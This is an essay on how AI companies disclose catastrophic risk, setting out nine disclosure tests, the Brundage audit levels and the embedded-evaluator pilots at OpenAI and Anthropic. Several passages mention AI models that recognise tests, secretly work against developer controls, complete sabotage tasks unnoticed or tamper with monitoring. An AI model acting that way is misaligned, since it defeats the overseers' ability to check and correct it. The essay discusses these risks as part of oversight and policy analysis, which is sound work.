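In 2023 the researcher Peter Barnett asked AI laboratories to say openly that they were trying to build AGI and that this could cause human extinction, and to explain which specific circumstances made them do it anyway. He also wanted them to name observable changes in the world that would lead them to consider stopping.

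A commenter on his post suggested a simpler page that gave the company's odds, such as a 10% chance that AI kills more than a billion people and a 3% chance that one of the company's own systems does so within five years. The commenter would have accepted even very optimistic figures, because readers could then see exactly where the company and its critics disagreed.

Another commenter thought the first company to publish such a page would lose business. If OpenAI gave a 10% chance of disaster while Meta called the subject fearmongering, customers might move to Meta and regulators might focus on OpenAI. Someone replied that Amodei had already given a figure of about 25% in public without obvious damage to Anthropic. Anthropic's share sale has since given another reason to doubt the worry, because investors who had read a warning about existential risk still bought the shares. But the prospectus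 very probably contained no odds, so nobody knows how much an official figure would harm a company.

Ben Pace thinks that people who are getting rich by building machines they believe could kill everyone should publicly debate a serious critic at least once. His opponent in an online discussion replied that only the arguments matter, not who makes them, and gave the example of a king who plans to vaccinate his people. If the king's physicians have already answered the objections, the vaccine doesn't become safer when the king repeats their answers. Pace answered that this works only if the king is right, and that his people need some way to hold him to account if he isn't.

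In a debate, a critic can ask an executive follow-up questions, which the reader of an essay can't. A company can provide some of this scrutiny in writing by quoting its best critics and answering them, as Amodei did with Calvin's complaints. But debates reward quick speakers, and an executive can take part in one and change nothing afterward.

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years of alignment work, published eight principles in 2024 for people racing to build a dangerous technology. One is that a company should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are larger. The company needs to write a case that includes the harms to outsiders, examine the benefits as sceptically as the risks, and submit the case to independent reviewers. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, because the estimates could easily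 be wrong by more than that, but he thinks 10 times might be.

Saunders also ranks nine kinds of evidence that a system is safe. Mathematical proof is at the top, though he considers it impossible for AI, and "vibes" are at the bottom. One step above vibes is an argument that nobody outside the company has examined. He puts patches in the lower half as well. A developer that stops one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause can't know how many similar faults remain.

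### What doctors and drug makers must say

In 1972 a federal appeals court in Washington decided Canterbury v. Spence, the case of a 19-year-old who became paralysed after back surgery. His surgeon knew that about 1% of such operations led to paralysis and had not told him. The court held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider important, even if other doctors usually don't mention them.

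The UK Supreme Court went further in Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), holding that doctors must tell patients about material risks and about reasonable alternatives. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention the risk because she expected women who knew of it to ask for a caesarean.

These rules suit AI better than securities law does in one respect, because they base disclosure on what matters to the person who may get hurt. By that standard, a 1% chance of catastrophe is plainly worth mentioning. But the comparison fails in another respect, because a member of the public who reads a system card can't opt out of the model's risks the way a patient can refuse an operation.

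Drug labels show how to describe likelihood in words without leaving readers to guess. In the European Union, a "common" side effect is one that affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 users, and a "rare" one affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. When Peter Knapp and colleagues told patients in 2004 only that constipation was a "common" side effect of a drug, the patients guessed their chance of getting it at about 34% on average. Patients who saw the figure guessed about 8%. American regulators can also require a boxed warning at the top of the label, so that readers don't miss a deadly side effect among minor ones.

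Drug companies calculate their risk figures by counting what happens to patients in trials. AI developers could likewise count cases of fraud or dangerous medical advice. They can't estimate the risk of extinction this way, but they could still define their terms and list the worst danger first.

### Nine tests

The tests below are based on these standards and on the faults in real disclosures described in earlier sections. The example sentences come from Alder, the invented developer with the broken filter.

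| Test | A sentence that passes | A sentence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst outcome:** does the company name the worst outcome it believes possible? | "We believe that AI systems like ours could kill most people on Earth." | "AI raises important safety challenges." |
| **Likelihood:** does it give odds or a range? | "We put the chance of that before 2036 at between 2% and 15%." | "We consider the risk low." |
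| **Total risk:** does it give absolute risk as well as a comparison with rivals? | "We estimate the risk from all developers at 10%, and think it would be 12% without us." | "Our models add little to the risks that already exist." |
| **Own product:** does it name its own product as a possible cause? | "Alder-3 could help a trained chemist make a nerve agent." | "Bad actors could misuse advanced AI." |
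| **Evidence:** can outsiders check it? | "Alder-3 completed 31 of 40 tasks, and an outside laboratory repeated ten of them." | "Extensive testing shows that Alder-3 is safe." |
| **Unknowns:** does it state what it doesn't know? | "We don't know how often Alder-3 recognises our tests. If it usually does, our alignment results mean little." | "No system is perfect." |
| **Consistency:** does this match what it tells other audiences? | "We gave our investors the same range in May." | "AI is just another tool", from a company that has warned investors about extinction |
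| **Timing:** does the warning arrive while people can still use it? | "We found on Tuesday that our filter had failed. We are telling customers today, before we know why." | "Earlier this year we resolved an issue with a filter." |
| **Stopping:** does it say what finding would make it stop? | "If Alder-3 completes any of these five sabotage tasks unnoticed, we will stop training it." | "We will pause if appropriate." |

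A disclosure must state the worst outcome, because voters can't weigh a danger that nobody has described to them. A company can easily write the word "extinction", and doing so may even make its product sound impressive, so a company that passes only this test has told the public very little. A company that sincerely believes a catastrophe is impossible can also pass by saying so.

A useful estimate of likelihood gives a number, the period it covers and a definition of the outcome. At a conference in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he meant scenarios that could destabilise society, threaten humanity's existence or involve severe misuse, so readers can't tell how much of the 25% is extinction. Developers object that any number would be a guess, but a word like "low" is also a guess, and a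 wide range at least shows how uncertain the company is.

A disclosure needs to estimate the total danger from AI because a company can truthfully claim to reduce that danger while it remains extreme. A company that justifies its work by pointing to its competitors has already made a judgement about them, so it can publish the assumptions behind that judgement even if it says it knows too little about their unreleased models to estimate a total.

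An adequate disclosure names the company's own model rather than referring to "AI" in general, so that customers can avoid the model and regulators can inspect it. The company's lawyers will worry, correctly, that a plaintiff could quote such a disclosure as an admission, but Anthropic accepted that risk when it told investors what its own models had done. For a harm with several contributors, such as mass unemployment, the company can say that it is one of them.

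The most informative evidence, such as a working method of attack, is often the most dangerous to publish. A developer can still publish most of the information listed in the STREAM standard and say which outsiders have seen the rest.

The history of the atomic bomb shows why a disclosure should state what is still unknown. Some of the physicists who built the bomb had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Saunders wrote that their calculations ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt before the first test, but a reader pointed out that Enrico Fermi and others were still rechecking them on the day of the test. In their published report, the physicists wrote that such a fire was unreasonable to expect. People often quote this but omit the report's last sentence, which called for further work because the argument was complex and good experiments were lacking.

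A company can abuse this test by listing so many uncertainties that readers miss the important one. Readers can guard against this by checking whether the company states which conclusion each uncertainty would undermine. Anthropic did so in the September draft of its prospectus, writing that models' awareness of testing "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

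Inconsistent accounts can be a sign that a company is telling people what they want to hear. A useful test is whether one audience would feel misled on reading what the company told another. This works better than comparing wording, because different wording proves little: a regulator needs more detail than a schoolchild using a chatbot, and executives sometimes change their minds.

A warning also has to come before people decide whether to use a model, or while victims can still protect themselves. Early warnings are sometimes wrong, so the company should say which facts it has confirmed.

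If no result could make a company stop, its safety tests can't affect its most important decision, which is whether to continue. Developers object that a stopping condition they write today may turn out to be badly chosen, and that a company that stops alone may let a careless rival take the lead. In partial answer, Saunders thinks a laboratory could stop making its models more capable and work on making the existing ones more reliable. He doesn't expect it to send everyone home. A company could also reserve the right to change its condition, as long as it publishes the change and the reason before any model meets the old condition.

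### What an auditor would have to see

A dishonest company could write nine sentences that pass these tests, so someone has to compare the sentences with what happens inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage and colleagues for independent inspection, sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). At each higher level, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
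|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
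| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data; any decision or process they choose to examine | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also hardware, tamper-evident logs and, at short notice, the buildings | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that it found no sign in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could say that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rules. Readers can learn whether the company kept its promises only from the second statement.

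In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already possible and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research, and the group thought these levels would be possible in 2027 at the earliest.

The levels apply to whole companies because an accurate audit of one model can still misjudge the overall danger. A company's best-known model may be well guarded while an internal one has weaker controls. Staff may also loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. The researchers therefore want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse if any of them stops being true.

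Money is a small obstacle for the largest developers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic took in $35 billion in the year to September, or about $1 million every 15 minutes. The science is a larger obstacle. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to make test results informative "outside of the specific settings" in which researchers test a model. An auditor with complete access would face the same problem.

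### How far the companies have let evaluators in

After Amodei and Altman promised in September to give evaluators access like an employee's, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Anthropic concedes that the rules on access, reporting and funding are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

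OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models secretly work against their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look at training, testing and internal use.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
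- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The outside assessors at OpenAI are serious researchers with access that outsiders rarely get, but they aren't treated like employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee trying to report a cover-up probably wouldn't want that. OpenAI replied that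 no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The pilots fall between assurance levels AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo will stay for months and see training data, as an AAL-2 auditor would. But Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is a central part of AAL-2, and its result is what a reader of OpenAI's promises most needs to know.

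Short visits also limit what good researchers can establish. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site and had so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One member, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often left out key details or was wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

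The most informative result so far comes from a METR study of Anthropic that began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

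A court may learn more than any assessor a company invites in, because a plaintiff can ask a judge to order the company to hand over its messages, while an embedded assessor depends on the company's consent. California has sued OpenAI over 80 alleged incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Telling necessary secrecy from evasion

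Some secrets protect the public. A developer shouldn't publish the prompt that gets past its biological filters, an unrepaired flaw in somebody's software or the layout of its own defences. A company can also hide an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive, and a reader who sees only a black rectangle can't tell the difference. Four questions help:

- **Does the company say that it removed something, what kind of thing it was, and why?**
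- **Does the reason fit?** A recipe is dangerous, but the number of times a filter failed usually isn't. Nadine Montgomery's doctor kept quiet because women might have chosen differently, and a company that withholds a fact because people would object to it is doing the same.
- **Has an outsider seen the missing part, and may that person say whether it changes the conclusion?**
- **Does the secrecy end?** Once a software maker has repaired a flaw, most of the reason for hiding the incident is gone.

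Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is fairly good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce has worse terms. Mowshowitz reports that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction matters because an internal model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

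METR's study of Anthropic is harder to judge. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed a lot from the study, and METR said the missing parts included some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would give away commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

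Protecting its roadmap is a good reason for Anthropic to hide its methods, but a weaker reason to hide how fast it is moving. Scripps News reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Anthropic might answer that a precise figure would push competitors to hurry. In its favour, Anthropic admitted making the redactions, METR had seen the data, and Anthropic let METR publish the main finding even though it was alarming. This looks more like caution than evasion, but commercial secrecy and public safety both favoured redaction, so outsiders can't tell which motivated it.

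An omission deserves more suspicion when the missing information has no security value. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, so it could hardly have claimed that the subject was too sensitive to mention. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditors may do. Readers can reasonably do the same when a developer omits information without explanation.

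### Three disclosures marked

The table applies the tests to Anthropic's prospectus, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

| Test | Anthropic's prospectus | Opus 5.5 system card | OpenAI's 2023 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | **Pass.** Names existential risk | **Partly.** Covers weapons and misalignment; relies on the August *Risk Report* for how a catastrophe could happen | **Partly.** Calls the risks existential but never mentions death or extinction |
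| Likelihood | **Fail.** Apparently gives no odds of catastrophe | **Fail.** Rates misalignment risk "low" without a number | **Fail.** Promises to act "as if" the risks were existential |
| Total risk | **Fail.** Warns about other companies' AI but estimates no total | **Fail.** Compares the model mostly with Anthropic's others | **Fail.** Mentions an unsafe race but no total |
| Own product | **Partly.** Names its models for weapons and break-ins, not for extinction | **Pass.** Assesses a named model | **Partly.** Says OpenAI is building the systems, but describes the harms generally |
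| Evidence | **Partly.** Describes real incidents; investors can't inspect the records | **Partly.** Reports tests, but outsiders can't repeat the most important ones | **Fail.** Contains no test results |
| Unknowns | **Pass.** Says it may notice a dangerous acceleration only afterwards | **Pass.** States limits of its alignment tests | **Pass.** Admits not knowing how fast AI will improve, and says why speed matters |
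| Consistency | **Partly.** Attributes to unnamed people a fear that its chief executive shares | **Partly.** Less urgent about faster progress than the later warning to investors | **Partly.** Much milder than Altman's "lights out for all of us" that year |
| Timing | **Pass.** Added a new warning before the shares went on sale | **Pass.** Came out on the day of release | **Partly.** Years before superintelligence, but three months after ChatGPT |
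| Stopping | **Fail.** Treats slowing down as a step for the whole industry | **Partly.** Uses danger thresholds; what follows depends on a separate policy | **Fail.** Promises to change its plans but gives no trigger |

All three documents fail on likelihood and total risk. A fair reader could excuse the system card, which is about one model, and the prospectus, which is about an investment. It would be odd to demand an estimate of humanity's total risk in every document a company publishes. A single page that all the other documents refer to would be enough, much like the one Barnett's commenter wanted, but Anthropic hasn't published one.

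Mowshowitz would probably mark the prospectus down on the worst outcome, since he thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk too briefly and too impersonally. It passes only because an investor who read the section would know the danger existed. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that the prospectus also warns about incidents that Anthropic's own models don't cause. That could earn it partial credit on total risk, although Anthropic is describing the danger to its business there.

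The prospectus's mark for timing is the most doubtful. On 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically faster progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR has since written that the company seemed to have met that definition already, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. If she is right, Anthropic warned investors that something might happen when they needed to know that it already had, which is the fault that got Alphabet and Facebook into trouble. If the definition allows Anthropic's reading, the warning came in time.

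The same dispute applies to the system card. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in the card that AI was already speeding up its progress by at least 1.5 times. An attentive reader could have inferred that a doubling might be close and could judge the card consistent, but most readers would have needed Anthropic to state that possibility explicitly.

OpenAI's essay does worst on these tests, partly because it is a short statement of plans from 2023, while the other two are long documents from 2026. A reader who takes "existential" to include extinction, as specialists do, could say it passes the test on the worst outcome. Its age does not excuse the missing trigger, because Soares had asked Altman to spell out that sentence before the final version appeared.
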